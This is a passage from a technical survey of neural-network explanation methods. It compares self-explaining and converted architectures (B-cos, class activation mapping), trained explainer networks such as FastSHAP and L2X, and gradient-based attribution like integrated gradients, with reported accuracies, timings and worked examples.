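Here h contains either the input features or a few concepts that a second network learns, and another network computes the weights θ. They concede that without further constraints such a model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network. Their solution is to add a penalty during training:

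λ · ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ Jₕ(x)‖

Jₕ holds the derivatives of h. When h is the input itself, the product rule gives ∇f(x) = θ(x) + Σᵢ xᵢ ∇θᵢ(x), so the penalty measures the second term, the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the weights. If that term is zero, the weights equal the gradient, so they describe how f changes when the input changes slightly.

This design replaces the whole classifier with the two networks and a sum, all of which must be trained with the new penalty. On MNIST, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested. On CIFAR-10 it was 78.56%, which the paper describes as normal for a network of that size. The network mislabeled one CIFAR-10 deer as a ship, and the explanation suggested that the blue background was responsible.

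Small changes to the input altered these explanations much less than those of LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods. However, the penalty trains the network for this kind of stability, and stable weights are not necessarily correct, since weights that never changed would also be stable.

Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2019), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, limit what each part of the network has access to. Every feature, or group of features, gets its own small "expert" network, and the output is the weighted sum

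y = Σᵢ aᵢ Eᵢ(xᵢ)

Further networks called gates produce the weights aᵢ, which are the explanation. An additional training objective pushes each weight towards the amount by which knowing that feature reduces the prediction error. The method therefore requires building and training a new network from the start. In a test that distinguished five cancers by the activity of 100 genes, this network had an error of 2.16%, compared with 1.10% for a standard network. Without the additional objective, the error was 4.86%, and the gates put all their weight on a single gene for each cancer.

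When the network was trained with the objective, previous medical research supported all ten of its highest-ranked links between genes and cancers. A random forest, which can only give average importances, also scored ten out of ten. In predicting demand for prescriptions, these networks took 2 seconds of processor time to produce explanations, while LIME took nearly three hours.

Schwab and colleagues argue that the separate experts stop information about one feature from leaking into another's score. This is true of the experts, but every gate uses information from all of them. In principle, two experts could always output 1 and −1 and leave the whole decision to the gates. The additional objective makes this less likely because it ties the weights to how useful each feature is.

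### Replacing only the end of the network

Class activation mapping, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, leaves most of an image classifier unchanged. The classifier's convolutional layers produce grids, each showing where in the picture some visual pattern occurs. In older networks like AlexNet and VGG, fully connected layers then mix all the positions, so the class score no longer splits neatly into contributions from different positions.

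Zhou and colleagues removed these layers. They added one convolutional layer and then global average pooling, which reduces each grid to a single number, its average. A final linear layer turns these numbers into class scores. If fₖ(p) is the value of grid k at position p, and w is the weight of that grid for class c, the score is (up to a constant factor)

S_c = Σₖ w_cₖ Σₚ fₖ(p) = Σₚ M_c(p), where M_c(p) = Σₖ w_cₖ fₖ(p)

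M_c is the saliency map. It comes from the same numbers as the prediction and needs no backward pass. The layers that compute the grids are still as opaque as before, so the map can show where the evidence for a class lies but not how the network recognised it.

The new layers need training, so Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each network on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. The error for the top guess rose from 31.2 to 33.4% for VGG and from 31.9 to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. AlexNet's error rose more, from 42.6 to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%.

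Some networks can produce maps without being rebuilt. GoogLeNet, for example, already ended in global average pooling. Zhou and colleagues still removed some of its layers to enlarge its grids from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects, with five guesses per image, the error was 49.3% for the original network and 43.0% for the modified one, which was trained without any boxes.

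### Changing every layer

B-cos networks change the basic operation of a neural network. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the results. A B-cos neuron first scales its weights to length 1 and then multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between x and w:

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w · x) / ‖w‖

With B = 1 the extra factor disappears. With B = 2, a neuron can only produce a large output if its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input. In the electrode example, the input was (2.5, 2), and weights of (1, −1) cancelled the heartbeat. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.11, so a B-cos neuron with these weights would output 0.04, compared with 3.2 if its weights pointed in the same direction as the input. Training therefore favours weights that resemble the patterns in the data. PatternAttribution instead estimates such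 patterns separately, without changing the weights.

B-cos networks also have no biases, the constants that neurons normally add to their sums. For any one input, the whole network therefore reduces to a single table of weights, y = W(x)x, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to the class score. This is also true of a ReLU network without biases, but its weights are usually hard to interpret, so the alignment is what makes B-cos explanations useful. W(x) still changes from image to image, and the table does not show why the layers produced those weights.

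Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, report accuracies for twelve image networks and for B-cos versions trained from scratch. The B-cos version was less accurate in eleven cases. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for one version of ResNet-50 and 10.3 for the smallest vision transformer (an image network built from attention layers).

### Converting a trained network

To avoid training from scratch, Arya and colleagues convert networks that already exist:

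1. Give the first layer six colour channels in place of three, by adding the complement of each colour. Each old weight w becomes w/2 for the colour and −w/2 for its complement, which leaves the result unchanged.
2. Treat every linear layer as a B-cos layer with B = 1. The weights keep their original lengths, so the predictions are still the same.
3. Set B to 2 and delete the biases, which does change the predictions.
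4. Fine-tune the network on its original task to recover the accuracy.

They thought a sudden change might damage the network, so they also tried raising B and shrinking the biases gradually. The sudden change worked about as well.

Fine-tuning lasted 90 epochs, or passes through the training images, which is as long as the training of a B-cos network from scratch. But most of the converted networks matched the accuracy of the B-cos version much sooner. These are some of the results on ImageNet, in percent correct:

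| Network | Original | Original after the same fine-tuning | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Epochs to match B-cos from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 29 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 46 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 77.3 | 10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 73.6 | 76.3 | 18 |
| Smallest vision transformer | 70.3 | 72.1 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 10 |
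| Largest transformer with convolutional first layers | 77.9 | 77.6 | 77.8 | 77.1 | Never |

Arya and colleagues report an average speed-up of 5.2 times. This average leaves out the two networks that never caught up.

They also write that converted networks often outperform the originals. The third column suggests this is mostly due to longer training. When the original networks got the same fine-tuning, they beat the converted ones in ten of twelve cases, usually by less than a point. The largest loss was in ResNet-50 with the newer weights, which fell from 80.9 to 77.3%. But it also fell to 77.7% when fine-tuned without conversion, so the fine-tuning seems to have caused most of the drop.

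To test the explanations, the researchers arranged several images in a grid and checked whether the map for each class fell on the right image. Conversion raised ResNet-18's score from about 21 to 87 out of 100, the same level as a B-cos network trained from scratch. This result depends on details that barely affect accuracy. For example, normalisation layers usually subtract an average, which works like a bias, but the converted networks skip this step. Restoring it lowered accuracy by half a point and the explanation score from 86.8 to 28.8.

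Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify images into categories given only by name. They trained the converted model to reproduce the original's internal representation of each image. When they trained it on ImageNet's images, its accuracy on ImageNet was 59%, compared with 60% for the original. Accuracy fell more on makes of car, from 54% to 37%, and on photographs of house numbers, from 30% to 11%.

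A converted network cannot explain what the network it replaced did, even if both are equally accurate. Two networks that are each right about 76% of the time could, in principle, disagree on up to 47% of images. If a bank's model refused a loan last month, the applicant needs an explanation of that model, and a more transparent successor with the same accuracy might have approved the loan. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that once a model has been trained, explaining it afterwards may be the only option. The objection no longer applies if the bank starts using the converted model, because its explanations then describe the decisions that customers get.

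### Retraining without rebuilding

A network can also be retrained for better explanations without any change in architecture. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, want to reduce the noise in ordinary gradient maps. At every training step, their method computes the gradient for each input, finds the features with the smallest gradients, and masks them. For images, this means replacing them with random values. The network then minimises

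L(f(X), y) + λ · KL( f(X) ‖ f(X̃) )

L is the usual classification loss and X̃ is the masked input. The second term grows as the predictions for the original and masked inputs differ more, so the network learns to ignore features with small gradients. The explanation is still a gradient map, which the network does not use to make its prediction.

Training a CIFAR-10 network this way took about 155 minutes, compared with 47 for standard training, and needed twice the memory. The maps had less background noise. On MNIST, removing the highest-scoring pixels also reduced accuracy faster than it did for a normally trained network. This may partly reflect a change in the network. If it relies on fewer pixels, removing them will reduce its accuracy more, even if the maps are no more faithful than before.

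Ismail and colleagues say their training preserves accuracy, but Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) report mixed results for it in *SaliencyDecor*. Accuracy fell from 94.6 to 92.9% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but rose from 93.6 to 94.3% on photographs of birds. Their own method, which also removes correlations between the network's internal features (whitening), reached 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 95.2% on the bird photographs.

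Karkehabadi and colleagues describe this as a training method that needs no architectural change. That is correct for their vision transformer, where the whitened features affect only the training loss. But their main algorithm feeds the whitened features into the final classifier, which adds a step to computing the prediction and so counts as an architectural change.

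## Separate networks trained to explain a frozen model

A team can train a second network, the explainer, to output attributions for a trained model without changing that model's architecture or weights. The explainer learns from many inputs in advance, then explains each new input quickly, in a single forward pass. Researchers call this amortisation because the computation used for training is spread over all later explanations. PatternAttribution's patterns are also learned once in advance, but they belong to particular neurons, whereas an explainer can have a completely different architecture from the model it explains.

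### FastSHAP

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains an explainer to output Shapley values, the game-theory averages that Štrumbelj and Kononenko used. In "not bad", adding "not" first leaves the score unchanged and adding it second raises the score by 0.8, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Adding "bad" first lowers the score by 0.4 and adding it second raises it by 0.4, so its value is 0. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the scores of the full review and the empty text, which here is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

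The usual estimator, KernelSHAP, finds these values by regression. Let v(s) be the model's score when only the features in the subset s are present. The Shapley values φ are the numbers that minimise the average over subsets of

( v(s) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ )², with the sum running over the features in s

provided that all the φᵢ together add up to v(all) − v(∅). The average gives more weight to very small and very large subsets. KernelSHAP solves this problem again for every prediction, much as LIME fits a new surrogate every time. FastSHAP instead makes φ the output of a network and minimises the same error over a whole training set:

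1. Draw an input, a class and a subset s at random.
2. Run the explainer, which outputs one number per feature.
3. If the numbers do not add up to v(all) − v(∅), spread the difference equally over the features.
4. Compare the sum for the features in s with the actual change, v(s) − v(∅), and adjust the explainer's weights to reduce the squared error.

Suppose the explainer outputs 0.6 for "not" and 0 for "bad". The total should be 0.4, so step 3 subtracts 0.1 from each, leaving 0.5 and −0.1. Under these values, "not" alone would raise the score by 0.5 and "bad" alone would lower it by 0.1. In fact, "not" alone changes nothing and "bad" alone lowers the score by 0.4, so the average squared error is 0.17. With the true Shapley values it is 0.16, the lowest possible. Training to reduce this error therefore moves the explainer's outputs towards the Shapley values without anyone having to compute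 them first.

FastSHAP needs only query access to the explained model, so it can explain models without useful gradients, including two large collections of decision trees in the paper's experiments. But v(s) requires a prediction from incomplete input, which most models can't give. Jethani and colleagues therefore train another network, which they call a surrogate, to reproduce the original model's predictions for complete inputs from versions with some features masked. Unlike LIME's surrogate, it is a full-sized model that covers all inputs. Ideally, it gives the original model's average prediction over the possible values of the hidden features, given the visible ones. Prediction difference analysis estimates the same kind of average by sampling patches.

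For images, the explainer was a copy of ResNet-50 whose last layers the researchers had replaced with one that outputs a 14 by 14 grid of scores for every class. These are the times in minutes on one graphics card (Imagenette is a ten-class part of ImageNet, and Grad-CAM is a fast gradient-based method):

| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training for FastSHAP, once | 694 | 146 |
| FastSHAP, 1,000 images | 0.04 | 0.04 |
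| KernelSHAP, 1,000 images | 454 | 1,090 |
| Grad-CAM, 1,000 images | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Each FastSHAP explanation takes about 2.4 milliseconds. On Imagenette, FastSHAP has to explain about 130 images before the time it saves over KernelSHAP makes up for its training time, and more than half a million before the same is true for Grad-CAM. Speed alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer an explainer network to a gradient method.

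On tables of census, bankruptcy and news data, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 queries per prediction to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass, and the fastest alternative needed 200 to 500. True Shapley values are too expensive to compute for images, so the researchers removed the highest-ranked squares first, or kept only those, and measured how often an evaluation model still agreed with the classifier. They averaged the result over all amounts of removal:

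| | Removing, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | Removing, Imagenette | Keeping, CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | Keeping, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP with the stand-in | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The evaluation model and the stand-in were both trained on randomly masked images, which probably favours explanations of the stand-in. KernelSHAP scored better on all four measures when it used the stand-in. The stand-in, as well as the explainer, may therefore contribute to FastSHAP's lead over the gradient methods.

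### Explainers that output masks

The earliest of these explainers produced masks. Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained a network to produce a small, smooth mask. The classifier's score should stay high on the visible part of the image and be low on the hidden part. In 2018, Chen and colleagues introduced L2X, which selects a fixed number of features while training a new predictor that uses only those features. CXPlain, by Schwab and Karlen (2019), computes attributions for a training set and then trains a network to reproduce them. This works with almost any attribution method, but the explainer also reproduces that method's faults. In the FastSHAP experiments, CXPlain was as fast as FastSHAP but scored worse on all four measures.

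*What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) trains an explainer that outputs a separate mask for every class. During training, it merges the masks for the classes that are really in the photograph and minimises a loss with four parts:

- The classifier should recognise the right classes from the visible part.
- The classifier should be as uncertain as possible about the hidden part.
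- The masks should be small, but not smaller than a set minimum.
- The masks should be smooth.

The first two parts require backpropagation through the frozen classifier, so this method needs access to gradients, whereas FastSHAP needs only queries. Training took up to 12 hours on the VOC-2007 photographs and up to two days on the larger COCO-2014 set. Once trained, the explainer produced masks for 210 images in 8 to 11 seconds, while RISE, which averages over many random masks, took 46 to 75 minutes on the same graphics card.

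Stalder and colleagues also tested whether the masks distinguish between classes. On photographs containing dogs, VGG-16 gave "dog" an average probability of 58%. The probability stayed at 58% when only the area inside the dog mask was visible, and fell to 6% when only the area inside the cat mask was. When they trained the same explainer with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, the cat mask left the probability at 58%, so those masks did little to explain why the classifier chose "dog".

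Because the explainer learns from the true labels, it could learn to find dogs independently of the classifier, so a sharp mask for the right class may not explain the classifier's prediction. Where the two networks disagree, Stalder and colleagues suggest that the explainer may have learned to detect some objects better than the classifier, which would be a fault in an explanation. But in one photograph without a bottle, the classifier gave "bottle" a probability of over 60%, and the explainer also produced a substantial bottle mask. Its masks for trains included the tracks. These examples suggest that the explainer learned at least some of the classifier's mistakes and biases.

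### Fine-tuning the explainer on one input

An explainer trained on thousands of images may miss what is unusual about a new one, so *Learning to Explain* (Barkan, Asher and colleagues, 2023), or LTX, also trains its explainer on each image it explains. The explainer starts as a copy of the explained network with a new output layer. It first trains on 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class, to hide as much of an image as possible while preserving the prediction. It then trains for up to 25 more steps on only the image to be explained. The explained network stays frozen throughout. Barkan and colleagues say that LTX needs only gradients with respect to the input, but copying the network also requires access to its weights.

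On a vision transformer, LTX scored 11.2, compared with 17.0 for the best rival, in a test that blacks out the most important pixels first and tracks how soon the predicted class changes (lower is better). But LTX can keep the version of the explainer that does best on a chosen measure for each image, and this test was one of the measures Barkan and colleagues used to choose. On the predicted probability, which they did not use for this, the lead was smaller, at 11.1 against 14.2. They do not report how much of the lead came from fine-tuning or how long fine-tuning took. In their one example, the prediction changed once 20% of the pixels were blacked out with the explainer before fine-tuning, and once 10% were blacked out after four steps of fine-tuning.

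*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) measures both the benefit and the cost. Its explainer, AHA, ranks the regions of an image, and training directly optimises two common test scores. Deletion is the average probability of the class as the top-ranked pixels disappear, and insertion is the average as they return to a blank image. Three steps of fine-tuning on each image had this effect for a vision transformer:

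| | One forward pass | After three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.138 | 0.121 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.611 | 0.649 |
| Seconds per image | 0.016 | 0.547 |

The improvement is modest for a 34-fold increase in time, and further steps added little. AHA trains on the same scores, so it should do well on them. But without fine-tuning it also narrowly led on a separate test designed to be less sensitive to the shape of the removed area.

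Fine-tuning matters more when the explained model has changed. Schinagl and colleagues retrained the transformer with a small white circle in every picture of sunglasses, and it learned to rely on the circle. The explainer trained on the original transformer still highlighted ordinary features of the class. Its map shifted to the circle over five steps of fine-tuning with gradients from the retrained transformer. An explainer can therefore go out of date when its model is updated, and its maps may look as convincing as before.

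AHA's initial training took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. Schinagl and colleagues calculate that, even with this training included, AHA takes less total time than ViT-CX, a method that perturbs each image separately, after about 19,000 explanations, or 52,000 with the three extra steps. They count elapsed time, and adding up the hours of all four cards would make both numbers about four times as high.

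### Masks that give away the answer

An explainer can score well by encoding the predicted class in its choice of which features to keep. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), L2X had to select a single pixel from each handwritten digit. Its predictor then named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel's value can't contain that much information about a digit's shape. The explainer had itself recognised the digit and chosen a pixel whose position the predictor had learned to associate with that digit. In the same way, an explainer for two-word reviews could keep the first word to signal a positive review and the second to signal a negative one, whatever the words were.

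This can happen because L2X trains the explainer and the predictor together. The paper proves that joint training with a penalty on every selected feature favours selecting at most one feature, if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. Joint training also tends to leave out features that only decide which other features matter. For example, a blood test for heart damage might determine whether a doctor should look at a heart scan or a chest X-ray. The explainer could select the correct image and omit the blood test, since the choice of image already reveals the test's result.

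The remedy is to train the predictor separately, on inputs with a random half of the features hidden, so that it cannot learn the explainer's code. One such predictor, EVAL-X, identified only 11.4% of digits from the pixels L2X selected, barely better than guessing. It identified 86.7% from the pixels selected by REAL-X, an explainer trained with this kind of predictor. This comparison favours REAL-X, because REAL-X and EVAL-X learn from similar masks, but REAL-X also did best when two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. Its average rank was 1.08, and the next best method's was 2.29.

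A frozen classifier can't learn to read a code hidden in the explainer's masks, but the explainer can still find masks that exploit the classifier's weaknesses. To make this harder, Schinagl and colleagues rank whole regions instead of single pixels during training and keep changing the grid that divides the image into regions.

A subtler leak occurs when the user chooses which class to explain. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital note saying a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance of readmission. An explanation for "readmission" could rank "denies" low because it counts against that class, and the remaining words might then suggest 80%. This problem affects LIME and Grad-CAM as well as FastSHAP. The paper's alternative, FastSHAP-KL, favours features that keep all class probabilities close to those for the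 full input.

### Classifiers that have never seen a mask

Masked images can confuse a classifier, as can the broken sentences LIME creates by deleting words. Stalder and colleagues note that their classifiers give relatively high scores to every class when the image is completely black. An explainer trained on such responses may learn how the classifier reacts to black areas instead of how it uses the photograph.

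A poor score on a masked image is also hard to interpret. ResNet-50's F1 score on VOC-2007 fell from 78.2% to 73.2% when only the area inside the masks was visible. The drop may come from the black background itself or from the loss of background details that the classifier normally uses.

FastSHAP's stand-in avoids this problem because it was trained on masked inputs, but it can differ from the model being explained. Suppose a lending model uses income but not the applicant's postcode. When income is hidden, the stand-in estimates it from the postcode, so the postcode gets some of the credit. Jethani and colleagues consider this an advantage because it shows what information each feature provides, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the lending model uses postcodes.

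The other solution is to fine-tune the explained model itself on masked inputs. Stalder and colleagues suggest similar retraining once the explainer works, using both original and masked images, but their purpose is to make the classifier less dependent on backgrounds. Either approach changes the model, so explanations of the new model may not apply to the old one's decisions, as with a converted B-cos network.

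Fine-tuning a model on masked inputs changes its weights but can leave every layer in place. In the FastSHAP image experiments, the classifier and the stand-in are both ordinary ResNet-50 networks with different weights. Papers on explainer networks also describe replacing layers, but in these experiments only the explainer has new final layers, and it doesn't make the predictions. LTX likewise adds its new output layer to a copy of the model.

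### Language models

Training an explainer once makes more sense when each explanation would otherwise take a lot of computation. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method like integrated gradients, which needs many passes per explanation, becomes impractical for a model with a trillion parameters. The delay is already noticeable for much smaller models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports an average of 3.47 seconds to explain one text, more than 150 times as long as a forward pass of BERT. It therefore computes Shapley values for a set of training texts and trains a model to predict these values for new texts, which is CXPlain's approach applied to text.

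Other explainers learn which tokens (words or parts of words) to hide. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) trains a simple model to choose these tokens using the hidden layers of the network it explains. The method needs access to the network's internal activations but doesn't change them when the network makes its own predictions. *LLM Explainability via Attributive Masking Learning* (Barkan, Toib and colleagues, 2024) also learns masks, and reports better results than earlier methods both on models like BERT and on models that generate text. In *A Learning-based Approach for Explaining Language Models*, the same group trains an explainer to hide as little as possible while changing the output substantially.

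Generated text makes it less clear what an attribution should explain, because the output is a sequence of tokens instead of a single class. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) explains the probability of the whole generated passage. Its method, AT2, does not need a full explainer network. A language model has many attention heads, each assigning weights to the earlier tokens as the model generates the next one. Some heads are much more informative than others. When a model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head concentrated on the three distances in the source text, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

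AT2 learns one coefficient θ for each head, and scores a source sentence s by

score(s) = Σ θₕ · (attention that head h pays to s), summed over all the heads

AT2 finds the coefficients θₕ by removing random parts of the input for a set of training examples and measuring how the probability of the model's answer changes. It then chooses the θₕ that best predict these changes. Explaining a new answer requires only the attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 is about as accurate as methods that remove parts of the input for every example, and several times more efficient. They also used its scores to delete unimportant passages before asking questions, which improved the answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The language model stays frozen, but AT2 can't be used through an interface that returns only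 text, because it needs the attention weights.

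## Gradient-based attribution on an unmodified model

Unlike an explainer network, which must train on many examples before it can explain anything, gradient methods need no training. They run ordinary backpropagation through a frozen model down to the input and turn the derivatives into an attribution. They therefore show how much one can find out about a prediction without first learning or estimating anything.

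### Four formulas

For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the most common versions are:

- Gradient: aᵢ = ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ
- Gradient times input: aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ
- SmoothGrad: aᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ ∂F(x + gₖ)/∂xᵢ, where each gₖ is random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ
- Integrated gradients: aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the last formula, α moves the input along a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to x (α = 1), and the integral is the average derivative along that line. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points.

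The gradient measures how much the output changes per unit change in a feature, which differs from the feature's total contribution to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the next pound should go into the second. But if the investor has put £10,000 into the first and £100 into the second, their contributions are £10,500 and £1,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the total contribution a global one.

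A linear model like this one has the same gradient at every input, so averaging the gradient along a path changes nothing. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes that integrated gradients then equals the gradient times the difference between input and baseline. In a non-linear network the two can differ.

### Half a "not"

The four scores for "not bad" fit the function

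F(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.4b + 0.8ab

where a is 1 if "not" is present, b is 1 if "bad" is present, and both are otherwise 0. Derivatives require values in between, although no review contains half a "not". They are

∂F/∂a = 0.8b and ∂F/∂b = −0.4 + 0.8a

At the full review, where a = b = 1, the gradient is 0.8 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad". Multiplying by the input changes nothing because both inputs are 1. SmoothGrad also gives 0.8 and 0.4 if it averages enough noisy copies, because the derivatives are linear in a and b and the noise cancels. The two values add up to 1.2, but the full review scores only 0.4 more than the empty text.

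Integrated gradients starts from the empty text and raises a and b together. The derivative for "not" climbs from 0 to 0.8 and averages 0.4. The derivative for "bad" climbs from −0.4 to 0.4 and averages 0. The total is 0.4, which is exactly the change in the score. Other baselines give other answers:

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
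| Integrated gradients from the empty text | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients from "bad" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients from "not" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The values 0.4 and 0 in the second row are also the Shapley values, but integrated gradients and Shapley values often give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. When the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the first number all the credit, because it is the smaller one along the whole path, while Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

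### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that reliably separates a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image. They instead listed properties that any attribution method should have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature has a non-zero attribution. A second part adds that a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
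- Implementation invariance: if two networks give the same output for every possible input, their attributions are the same, however their layers are arranged.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

The plain gradient breaks the first axiom. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets an attribution of zero even though the output depends only on x. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 on half the path and 0 on the other half, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which alter the backward pass, can handle saturation but break implementation invariance.

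Many other paths from baseline to input also satisfy all three axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features with equal values and interchangeable roles. Averaging over several paths can do this too, and Shapley values are one such average. None of the axioms determines the baseline.

Completeness also provides a check on the approximation. With 20 steps and the gradient taken at the end of each step, the words in "not bad" get 0.42 and 0.02, which total 10% too much. With 300 steps, the error is below 1%. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, and they advise developers to add steps if the total is off.

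### What the methods demand

All four methods need gradient access and a model with useful derivatives. The completeness proof for integrated gradients requires a continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere. ReLU networks qualify despite their kinks, but random forests, whose output changes in steps, do not. He, Tu and colleagues (2019) therefore overstate the method's generality when they write, in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, that it does not need a differentiable model.

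Text is not made of continuous numbers, so gradient-based methods work on the words' embeddings. *Shapley in Context* (2026) argues that this may distort the relationships between words, and recommends Shapley values because they need only whole words.

The methods in this section require no fitting, architectural change or retraining. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, says gradient times input has "no fitting step", whereas its version of LIME fits a surrogate to 1,000 samples for each explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) likewise contrast gradient methods with methods that "learn" an explanation for each sample. They do not suggest that this learning changes the model. Their phrase "each sample" is also loose, since their list includes Dabkowski and Gal's explainer, which is trained once.

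The gradient and gradient times input each take one forward and one backward pass. SmoothGrad needs one backward pass per noisy copy, and integrated gradients needs one per step. *AGOP-IxG* uses 50 steps, He and colleagues use 300, and Sundararajan and colleagues use up to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation model. Ancona and colleagues point out that the number of passes does not depend on the number of input features. Each output needs its own passes, however, so explaining every word of a 20-word translation with 300 steps per word takes 6,000 backward passes.

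Such explanations can reveal faults in a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms got identical attributions although their neighbours differed, because the flawed architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. The researchers found this flaw without changing the network, although correcting it would require a change.

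### Aligning words in a translation

In one case from machine translation, researchers specifically wanted to leave the model unchanged. Word alignment means finding the source word that each translated word comes from. In 2019, researchers could run a separate alignment program, add an extra module to the translation model, or read the alignment from the model's attention weights. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, instead used gradients, which require no "parameter update or architectural change".

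They also objected to attention weights. A translation model computes these weights before it chooses the next word, so they are the same for every possible next word, even if two of them correspond to different source words. A gradient is computed from the probability of one particular output word, so it can differ between them.

Their method has three steps:

1. Backpropagate from the probability of an output word to the embedding of every source word.
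2. Multiply each embedding by its gradient, number by number, and add up the products. This is gradient times input, with one total per word.
3. Repeat with 30 noisy copies of the embeddings, average the totals, and align the output word with the highest-scoring source word.

To test it, Ding and colleagues made the models produce existing human translations and compared the results with alignments made by hand. These are the alignment error rates in percent for German to English, where lower is better:

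| | Convolutional model | Recurrent model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Gradient times input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| The same with SmoothGrad | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

Without smoothing, gradients were much worse than attention weights for the transformer. Smoothing cut their error by more than half, to 36.4%. Adding the same noise and averaging the attention weights raised their error slightly, to 55.8%, so noise alone does not explain the improvement. The 36.4% figure is slightly optimistic because Ding and colleagues chose the noise settings on 30 of the test sentences. But the same settings also worked for English to French, where smoothing cut the transformer's gradient error from 69.1% to 29.7%, compared with 48.1% for attention weights.

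On German to English, some tools designed for alignment did better than the unmodified convolutional model. The alignment program GIZA++ had an error of 21.0%, and the best model with an extra module had 26.6%. The convolutional model was close behind at 27.3%, slightly better than another alignment program, fast-align, at 28.4%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They measure agreement with human annotators, so an error may come from the explanation, the translation model or an ambiguous sentence. Ding et al. suggest using simpler tasks to compare saliency methods. He et al. tested the effect on the model more directly by hiding the words that integrated gradients ranked highest. This damaged translations more than hiding the words with the highest attention weights. Hiding words one at a time and measuring the damage was better than integrated gradients at finding the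 single most important word, but worse at finding sets of two or more.

### Saturation, baselines and noise

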